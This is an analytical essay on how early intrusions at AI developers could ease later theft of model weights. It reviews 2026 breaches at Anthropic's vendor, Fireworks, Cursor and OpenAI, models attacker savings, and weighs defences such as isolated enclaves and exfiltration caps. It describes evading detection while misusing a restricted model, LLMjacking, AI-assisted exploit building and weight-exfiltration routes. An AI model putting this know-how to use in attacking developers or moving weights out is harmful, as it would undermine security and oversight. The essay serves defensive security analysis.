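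Anthropic confirmed to reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The company had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Sources cited in Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* placed the access in an external development platform, separate from the service Anthropic's customers normally use to access its models. Neither account confirms that the Mercor breach played a part.

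The evidence for how the group found the model comes from Bloomberg's source, who seems to be the contract worker. The source's screenshots and live demonstration make the group's access to the model quite credible, but they don't show how the group found it.

If the source is right, the Mythos leak is the closest public parallel at an AI developer to the claim about early access. Someone broke into a supplier, Mercor, before the model was available, and the material included a technical detail about where Anthropic puts its models. That detail became useful on the day a valuable model appeared. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the format as knowledge that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, so an early intruder's material can help people who had nothing to do with the original break-in.

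Knowing the address format may not have saved the group much work. A contractor with permission to use Anthropic's other models could presumably see their addresses, and the group's bots were already searching for the same kind of detail. The address alone would also have been useless to a stranger. The guess worked because a contractor's existing permission apparently opened a model that the contractor was not supposed to have. The contractor was the hard part to obtain. Ram Varadarajan, the head of a security company, told SiliconANGLE that the breach needed only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess".

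According to the source, the group asked Mythos for simple things such as basic websites and avoided anything related to hacking so that Anthropic would not notice them. They were still using the model when Bloomberg published its story on April 21, and the source said they could also reach several other unreleased Anthropic models.

The group could use the model, which is much less than having its weights. The weights stayed on the servers, and the developer could still limit or cut off the group's access. Of the six steps of a theft, the group needed a way in, an address and an identity. It never had to reach the storage or move anything large.

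David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access to Mythos. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too. That doesn't follow, because a member of the forum held a valid permission. But a state is better able than a chat group to recruit or hack one of several thousand people, so Lindner's worry is reasonable even though there is no evidence that China got in.

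### Fireworks AI: two intrusions in one month

Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, and in July 2026 investors valued it at $17.5 billion. On October 6 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, which are automated tests of how well a model performs. Customers had stored keys and tokens in those settings so the tests could connect to the customers' other systems.

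On October 23, a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines had a security incident. The next day, the intruder went through the provider to reach those machines and ran an "unauthorized workload," according to Fireworks' account, quoted in Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the intruder took tens of thousands of files in this second breach, some containing customer data.

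This sequence suggests that the first intrusion helped with the second. The intruder could have learned which provider hosted the research machines, or kept a credential that worked on them. Fireworks began replacing credentials on October 6, but it could have missed some, as Cloudflare did with four in the same situation, and 18 days is enough time to use one.

The public facts so far don't establish any of this, so the pair of intrusions fails the test. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder obtained its internal credentials. The intruder reached the research machines through a breach at another company, which it may have attacked for reasons unrelated to Fireworks. It is also unclear whether the same people carried out both intrusions. Fireworks' wording about the second, "the unauthorized third party", suggests a single culprit, and *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) treats the two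 as stages of one attack. But Claims Journal reports that the company tied a criminal group to the early October incident and gave no information about who carried out the later one.

The second intrusion does show a weakness that an intruder with early access could exploit. New models are made on research machines, and those at Fireworks ran on another company's infrastructure. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected the intruder the same day, then moved some customers' training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. It also acted to stop the intruder from creating new credentials, which is how Cloudflare's intruder had tried to keep access after the stolen ones were cancelled.

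The clearest use of what the first intruder took came almost at once, against Uber, which had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to work in. Uber says that on October 7, the day after Fireworks noticed the misuse, someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data in that environment. Uber's alerts did not go off. Fireworks told Uber on October 9, and Uber then cut the connection. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of its customers' workspaces. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all of the customers' losses.

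Fireworks believes the criminals in the October 6 incident wanted access to models. Google's security researchers call this LLMjacking: stealing a company's access to AI models and reselling it while the company pays the bill. Greig reports that some victims received more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and that a few owed a total of $1 million before they could shut the thieves out. Some gangs break in and pass the access to others, as in ransomware.

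Weights are of little use to a gang like this because it would still need chips to run them, while stolen access lets it use the victim's chips and electricity. So break-ins at AI companies can become much more common without anybody coming closer to stealing weights. But the break-ins also give the gang credentials and files that somebody else might buy for a different purpose.

### Cursor: from a supplier's key to a tampered product

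Cursor makes an AI coding tool and used Fireworks to train and run models. Its post-mortem, *An update on our recent security incident*, describes a series of thefts, each of which made the next possible.

An attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks for a storage area. The storage held traces, which are records of what coding agents read and did while working for users. Cursor was allowed to use these for training, and most dated from 2025. Cursor should have removed any passwords before storing the traces, but a small number of traces still contained working credentials. Starting with those, the attacker got into several online services that Cursor's staff used and found archived source code, customer support mail and more credentials.

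On October 29 the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an add-on for code editors, with malicious copies. The copies stayed in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. Cursor blocked the attacker's last observed attempt on November 1.

This case passes the three-part test more clearly than any other at an AI company. The attacker started with a key that opened only one read-only storage area, the stolen items are identifiable, and Cursor traced each step to the one before. Cursor had little reason to invent the chain, since two of its links were the company's own mistakes. Old credentials also did real damage, as one would expect from GitGuardian's figures. Credentials in traces from 2025 were probably at least ten months old when the attacker used them.

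AI developers are especially exposed to this kind of leak. A coding agent's trace contains whatever the agent came across, including any passwords in the files it opened, and developers save many traces because they make good training data. Microsoft found that passwords had accumulated unintentionally in its staff's email. They can accumulate in a developer's training data in the same way, and the developer may give copies of that data to suppliers that help train its models.

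The attacker never entered the separate code hosting system from which Cursor ships its own software, and no key for signing releases was exposed. The attacker altered finished files in a cache, the temporary store from which the marketplace served them, so the genuine extension's original source stayed clean. The North Korean hackers had done much the same at Safe{Wallet}.

Cursor responded much as Cloudflare had. It replaced every credential in use on its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had seen, and reinstalled all its production systems. It also switched off more of its services than the evidence required, which disrupted the product for a while. Cursor lists its detection of the attacker before the tampering. If events happened in that order, the attacker still had at least one credential on October 29 that nobody had cancelled.

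### Source code on sale, and source code on show

Private source code has leaked from several AI developers since the spring of 2026. In March, Anthropic accidentally exposed the code of its coding tool, Claude Code. The attacker at Cursor later counterfeited the tool's extension, but the exposed code isn't part of Cursor's account of the counterfeit. Also in March, an error in Anthropic's web publishing system revealed that Mythos existed.

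*Closing the AI Security Gap* considers the run of lapses at Anthropic more concerning than the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. That may be fair as a judgment of each company's general standard of care, but the OpenAI forum looks more useful to someone who later tries to steal weights. Anybody could already install and study Claude Code, and Anthropic was going to announce Mythos anyway, whereas outsiders had no other way to read what OpenAI's researchers were telling each other.

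Mistral's source code is a clearer loss. In September 2026 someone offered for sale what appeared to be the company's code. Mistral denied a new breach, and the material resembled code that had leaked in May (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*). If Mistral is right, the sellers expected someone to pay for a copy at least four months old. No later break-in using the code has come to light. Such a sale also lets a spy who failed to get in early buy what an early intruder took. Because Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, the code may be worth more than most of the weights it helped to produce.

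In June 2026 three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI gained access to OpenAI's private repositories, which held the most valuable code in the record, and told the company. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the code contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". The incident became public only in September, when *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) described how the researchers had done it.

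The researchers began with OpenAI's public user forum. It ran on common forum software with an image-handling flaw for which a fix had been available for about a year. Staff signed in to the forum through the same login system that controlled their access to internal tools, and a mistake in that system's configuration let the researchers take over an employee's account. From that account, they could open the private code. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report.

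This is evidence against the claim about early access. The three researchers started with no foothold and no stolen documents, did none of the mapping that takes Volt Typhoon months, and were viewing OpenAI's private code about a day after writing their first attempt at an attack, so a thief may not need years of preparation. But the researchers stopped at the code. Reaching and moving the weights would have required knowledge that a login to a code repository doesn't automatically provide.

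The case is also some evidence that attackers can gain by keeping old material until better models arrive. On June 23 the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to build an attack that worked on their own copy of the forum software but failed against OpenAI's. The next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which quickly found a way past the protection that had stopped them. The flaw and the forum had not changed. This is only one example, but it is stronger evidence than a prediction that next year's models will find more in the same stolen files.

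OpenAI was lucky in who found the route. The fix for the image flaw had been public for about a year, so a spy could have worked out the same attack earlier, though nothing published suggests that one did.

### Borrowing an employee's name

Hackers have used the last of the six yields, employee identities, in an attack that apparently required no theft. In February 2026 a group posing as a senior Anthropic employee wrote to a policy analyst at an American think tank, asking for comments on the military use of Claude. From July the same group posed as two former American officials and invited experts to join a fake panel or help with a Senate report. Later messages carried malicious files or tried to trick the recipients into revealing their passwords.

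*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the security firm Proofpoint linked the hackers to China by their malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking. The hackers approached fewer than ten people, who worked on subjects such as AI regulation and export controls. Proofpoint concluded that the hackers wanted to know how the United States makes AI policy and were not trying to steal technology.

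The hackers were therefore not targeting Anthropic, and there is no sign that they had been inside its network. The names of an AI company's senior people are on its website, its research papers and conference programmes, so impersonating one of them takes no preparation. LastPass's intruder needed to know which four of the company's engineers held the keys, which outsiders could not look up. An early intruder at an AI developer likewise gains little from a list of staff unless it shows who can read the complete weights.

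## How much early access would save a weight thief: a worked estimate and the objections

None of the incidents at AI developers shows how much an early intruder saves, but a simple model can show what the savings depend on. The numbers in the example are invented, and the real ones could be very different.

### The model

A theft consists of steps, and each step costs the thief some work. Material stolen earlier spares the thief that work if it is still accurate when the theft begins. The expected saving is the cost of each step multiplied by the chance that the material for it is still good, added up over all the steps:

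saving = sum over the steps of (cost of the step × 2^(−t/h))

In this formula, t is the age of the stolen material and h is its half-life, the age at which it has an even chance of still being good. Material with a half-life of 18 months has a 25 percent chance of still being good at three years.

Suppose the whole theft takes 130 person-weeks and the thief first got into the company 24 months earlier. Early access saves no work on the last step, moving the weights file out.

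| Step | Cost (person-weeks) | Half-life (months) | Chance a 24-month-old copy is still good | Saved by a one-off copy | Saved by a live foothold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the layout | 20 | 18 | 40% | 7.9 | 20 |
| Finding the right people | 15 | 36 | 63% | 9.4 | 15 |
| Obtaining credentials | 25 | 6 | 6% | 1.6 | 25 |
| Learning the training pipeline | 30 | 18 | 40% | 11.9 | 30 |
| Moving the file out | 40 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
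| Total | 130 | | | about 31 (24%) | 90 (69%) |

A thief who copied everything once and left saves about 31 weeks, while one who has a live foothold and has kept all four yields up to date saves 90. Credentials account for most of the gap between the two, because they take 25 weeks to obtain and a two-year-old set will almost certainly have stopped working. Finding the right people takes the least effort of any step, yet it accounts for nearly a third of the time saved by the one-off copy.

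The six-month half-life for credentials is the assumption most open to doubt. It suits a company that replaces its credentials regularly. GitGuardian's figures for credentials leaked in public code suggest something nearer seven years for those that survive the first few months. The table shows what happens if only this number changes:

| Half-life of credentials | Saved by a one-off copy | Share of the whole theft |
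|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 29 weeks | 23% |
| 6 months | 31 weeks | 24% |
| 18 months | 39 weeks | 30% |
| 7 years | 50 weeks | 38% |

If a company already replaces its credentials often, doing so twice as often gains it almost nothing, at least against a thief who waits two years. Neglecting to replace them increases the thief's saving by more than half. The live foothold saves the thief 90 weeks in every row, because the thief can collect the new credentials as the company issues them.

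### What the sum leaves out

The estimate includes the work saved at the time of the theft but not the work of the earlier intrusion. If gathering the material two years early took the same 90 weeks as gathering it later, a thief with a one-off copy would have worked 90 weeks to save 31. Early collection reduces the total work only if it takes at most about a third as much effort as late collection. That is believable for a young company with few barriers and few people watching. But the thief also has to guess which companies will train a model worth stealing. If only one in five of the targeted companies does, the expected saving falls to about six weeks per company.

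Stale material can also leave a thief worse off, though the formula gives it a value of zero. An out-of-date map might send the thief to a server the company has since turned into a decoy, and a cancelled password sets off an alarm when somebody tries it.

The live foothold would save at most 90 weeks, because the intruder needs time to catch up after each change. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* models a defender who periodically rearranges real systems and decoys, which resets the attacker's knowledge to its starting level. The attacker's chance of telling the two apart then grows as 1 − e^(−κt), where t is the time since the change and κ is how fast the attacker learns. Suppose an intruder recovers half of the missing knowledge every two months, and the company opens a new cluster one month before the theft. By the time of the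 theft, the intruder would have regained only about 29 percent of the knowledge of layout and pipeline, and the live foothold would save about 55 weeks instead of 90.

Discovery matters less in this model than one might expect. Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage was 122 days. Suppose the company expels an intruder after four months and replaces every credential. Twenty months later, the intruder's last copy of the names, maps and pipeline notes would still save about 33 weeks, slightly more than an unnoticed thief would save with a one-off copy. The model is weak here because a company that has caught an intruder may do far more than replace credentials. Cloudflare spent six weeks on its response. A developer might also redesign the systems that the intruder saw, which would shorten every half-life in the model.

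Source code does not appear in the table, because its value can rise with age and a half-life describes it badly.

### A new enclave

By the time a developer has weights worth stealing, it may have moved them somewhere the early intruder never saw, such as an enclave (an isolated network with its own access rules). The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes one in detail.

All work on the protected models takes place on a network with no connection to any outside network. Inside it, weight enclaves contain the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train and run the models. Each enclave occupies a single site. Nobody can write or try out code interactively in an enclave, because every program has to pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and anything too large for that limit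 has to travel on encrypted disks. Staff need the highest of five clearance levels to enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

Most ordinary credentials would be useless against this design, because the accounts would be new and the chips would prove their identity with keys that the manufacturer built into them. Maps of the old network would not help, because that network would no longer connect to anything the thief wants. A live foothold in the company's offices would not get the thief across the gap either.

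Of what an intruder learned early, the staff names would remain the most useful. A developer would probably choose experienced staff to run the enclave, and an intruder who had read the staff's mail two years earlier would know who they were likely to be. But compromising one person would no longer be enough. At LastPass, a single engineer's vault supplied two of the three keys, whereas Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. They also want the company to vet these people again every 13 months.

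Source code and some of the pipeline knowledge would also remain useful, because the developer is unlikely to rewrite its training software from scratch. Code that staff wrote outside would go through testing and signing, then run next to the weights. The SVR's backdoor in SolarWinds' product carried a valid signature, so signing helps only if the tests catch an intruder's changes. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that current chips can't stop an attacker from leaking data by combining operations that are harmless individually. Someone who had studied the developer's code for years would have a better chance of finding such a combination.

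If the enclave made maps and credentials worthless but changed nothing else, the one-off copy in the example would save about 21 weeks instead of 31. The time saved by a live foothold would fall much more, from 90 weeks to 45, even if the intruder's knowledge of people and pipeline stayed current.

This objection would make early access worthless only if the enclave were new in every respect. The developer would need new accounts and signing keys, a thorough review of any code it brought in, and custodians chosen in the knowledge that spies might have their names. It would also have to finish the enclave before the weights existed. Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against a leading state's best efforts. A company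 that built its enclave in a hurry might well connect it to its existing login system, which would make old credentials useful to attackers again.

### The size of the file

The example assumes that early access saves no time on the last step, because it doesn't make the file any smaller. A critic may still object that 40 weeks is far too little for that step, because getting terabytes past a watchful defender is nearly the whole problem. If it took 400 weeks, the whole theft would take 490, and early access would save 6 percent of that time with a one-off copy and 18 percent with a live foothold. The thief would save the same number of weeks as before, but they would make little difference to the total.

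Moving the file could also take less time. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression could cut the time from months to days. If the step took 10 weeks instead of 40, the whole theft would take 100 weeks, and a live foothold would save 90 percent of that time, because the thief could do a larger share of the work in advance.

Knowledge of the pipeline might still help a thief hide the transfer among ordinary ones, which would lower the risk of discovery. A count of person-weeks doesn't include that benefit.

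Whether the objection holds depends mostly on the cap. Thiergart and colleagues propose that hardware limit the outgoing data rate so tightly that a theft takes too long to be worthwhile, even if nobody notices it. Stealing a file the size of Kimi K3 would take two years at a cap of about 25 kilobytes a second, and a compressed copy would need a lower cap to take as long. A rate of 25 kilobytes a second carries roughly 4,000 words of English a second, which might be enough for a group of researchers but not for a public service with millions of customers.

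Thiergart and colleagues instead expect the most advanced models to create more of their value by doing research inside the company, where little data has to be sent out. Even so, they say the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

The cap also has to cover every complete copy of the weights, in all five of the environments RAND listed, because a thief will choose the one with the loosest limit. An old map or an engineer's mail would help the thief find it. Developers have started on weaker versions of the cap. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic is blocking outgoing traffic by default on its computing clusters. If developers enforced a tight cap in hardware wherever the weights went, the theft would fail even if early access had saved the thief some effort.

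### States that can enter at any time

Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness gives the best-known account of what intelligence agencies can do, including taking over an iPhone with only its number and getting into an isolated nuclear weapons programme. It also reports a security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights of a future advanced AI if that were its top priority, even after a private company's crash security programme. If so, it hardly matters whether spies got in two years ago, because they could get in next week.

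As far as labor goes, this objection is right about the strongest attackers. RAND describes a standard operation by a leading state as the work of 100 people for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks. Saving 31 person-weeks would be less than 1 percent of that, and saving 90 would be less than 2 percent. The saving would matter more to a criminal gang, which RAND describes as ten people working for several months. The hypothetical theft of 130 person-weeks would occupy the whole gang for three months, and a live foothold would cut that to about one month.

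AI is making it easier for everyone to break into networks, which strengthens the objection. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step simulated network attack. If thieves can learn a network as quickly as the agents at Hugging Face did, an old map of it saves them very little.

But even a state with many ways into a company may need months after getting in to find the few people and machines that matter for the theft, and the search creates activity that defenders could detect.

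The objection that such attackers don't need early access is also partly circular, because the most capable attackers RAND describes already have access built up over decades. These states may be able to enter when they like partly because they are already inside the company or one of its suppliers, as Volt Typhoon was inside American utilities.

This objection holds only if a state can both break in and do all the reconnaissance quickly and quietly. The agents at Hugging Face worked quickly but not quietly. For a leading state, then, early access probably saves very little money. Any real benefit would be saved time and a lower risk of discovery.

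### Raising the defences later

A developer might reasonably tolerate intruders now, while its models aren't worth stealing, and protect the weights properly when they become dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this some support, since it says a coordinated effort could make some security improvements fairly quickly. It adds that closing the gaps would require substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings.

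Estimates of how long the strongest defences would take vary a good deal:

| Source | Estimate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | About 12 months from SL3 to SL5 | Top-priority government effort, with AI that is superhuman at cybersecurity |
| SL5 Task Force | Three to six months to activate SL5 | Years of preparation beforehand |
| Nevo | Years | Starting from the position when he wrote |

The first estimate comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. Dean defined protection against an attacker as a 95 percent chance of stopping it from taking the weights within two months. He polled professionals at security workshops, who leaned towards thinking that reaching SL5 would take more than six months, even with government help at the highest priority. In his scenario, China steals the leading American model's weights in early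 2027, and the company moves up to SL4 only after the theft.

The shorter estimate is an argument for starting early. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the SL5 Task Force's mission as giving American AI companies the option to reach SL5 within three to six months of choosing to, and the draft standard uses six months. Both figures depend on buildings, hardware and vetting procedures being ready beforehand. Thiergart and colleagues point out that security features must be included before a chip's design is final, so a developer that asks for them late has to wait for a later chip. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that suitable isolated facilities can take years because they need specialised construction, formal approval and perhaps the government's help.

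Anthropic's own record is the closest thing to a test. Its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of past safety targets, shows that it planned a small-scale trial of its main work under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May 2026 it postponed the first stage to September so that staff could work on security across the company, and said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run real work in them to measure the lost productivity. It had also begun using some of the controls and planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

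In five months Anthropic went from doubting the idea to planning to use it. That is fast progress, and it supports the objection. But the October plan covers running models and doesn't mention training them. Anthropic had also put most of its effort into software and left physical security, where the long delays are, for later.

Improvements across a whole company can help sooner. ITPro reports that Anthropic is also strengthening identity checks on its internal services and retiring old ones. Measures like these shorten the time that whatever an intruder has already copied stays useful. If they halved every half-life in the example, a one-off copy would save the thief 14 weeks instead of 31. A live foothold would still save 90 weeks until the company found it.

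How much early access matters depends on how fast the developer can put up defences. Suppose a team of ten splits the work of the hypothetical theft evenly. The team needs 13 weeks starting from outside, about 10 with a one-off copy, and 4 with a live foothold. If the defences take a year, the team succeeds from any of these starting points, and early access makes no difference. If they take two months, the team gets the weights only with a live foothold. If they take three weeks, the team fails in all three cases.

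Real thefts from a defended company would presumably take longer. If every step took four times as long, the three teams would need 52, 40 and 16 weeks. The task force's six months would then be enough to stop the first two teams but not the third. So a developer that prepares well and can raise its defences in months is much safer against newcomers, and its main remaining worry is a thief who is already inside.

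Tightening security later can therefore work only if the developer has prepared the slow items in advance and searches for intruders and expels them before or while it raises the defences. Aschenbrenner argued that imposing state-proof security all at once would also slow research far more than building it up gradually. That seems right, though a company that never trains a dangerous model would have built up that security unnecessarily.

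### The larger early prize

An early intruder at an AI developer may want algorithmic insights instead of weights. These insights are there from the beginning and may be worth more than any one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish stealing a model that can be used at once from gaining the ability to build many models. They cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were two years out of date would need eight times as much computing power to match the leader.

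Insights are also far easier to steal than weights. Dean compared stealing a month's most important secrets, about a kilobyte of text, with moving two terabytes of weights in the same time. The weights are two billion times larger, though he put the ratio at around a million. He thought an amateur might get the secrets by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000. The insight behind the transformer, the design most language models use, is simple enough that somebody could have given it away in a conversation at a party.

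The critic says that if valuable theft is already under way, it makes little sense to worry about how it might help with another theft years from now. Some valuable theft is certainly under way, as the cases of Linwei Ding and Mistral show. There is much less public evidence that states have constant access to the leading developers' systems. Aschenbrenner quoted the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that China was downloading all the developers' research every night, but Andreessen offered this only as an assumption.

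The objection is right that a developer able to protect only one thing this year should probably protect its insights. But it also removes one of the estimate's biggest problems. A thief who breaks in only to prepare for a later theft may spend more time on it than the 31 weeks that a one-off copy will save. A spy who is already inside for the research spends little extra time, so nearly all of the 31 weeks are a net saving. If the spy keeps returning for new research, that is reason enough to maintain a live foothold, whether or not the weights would justify it.

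The objection holds only if the insights leak by routes that give the thief no foothold, which may often be the case. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about employees who talk too much at conferences or are hired away by a rival. Neither puts an intruder on the network, although both tell a spy which employees know what.

Another route is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model, without access to that company's internal systems. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the US agencies accused six companies based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale.

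A rival would also have to lose interest in the weights once it had the insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights work as soon as the thief can run them. A well-equipped state could use the insights to train its own model and might never need to steal one. A state short of chips would find the weights much more attractive, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The same spies could want the insights now and the weights later, when they are worth the risk.
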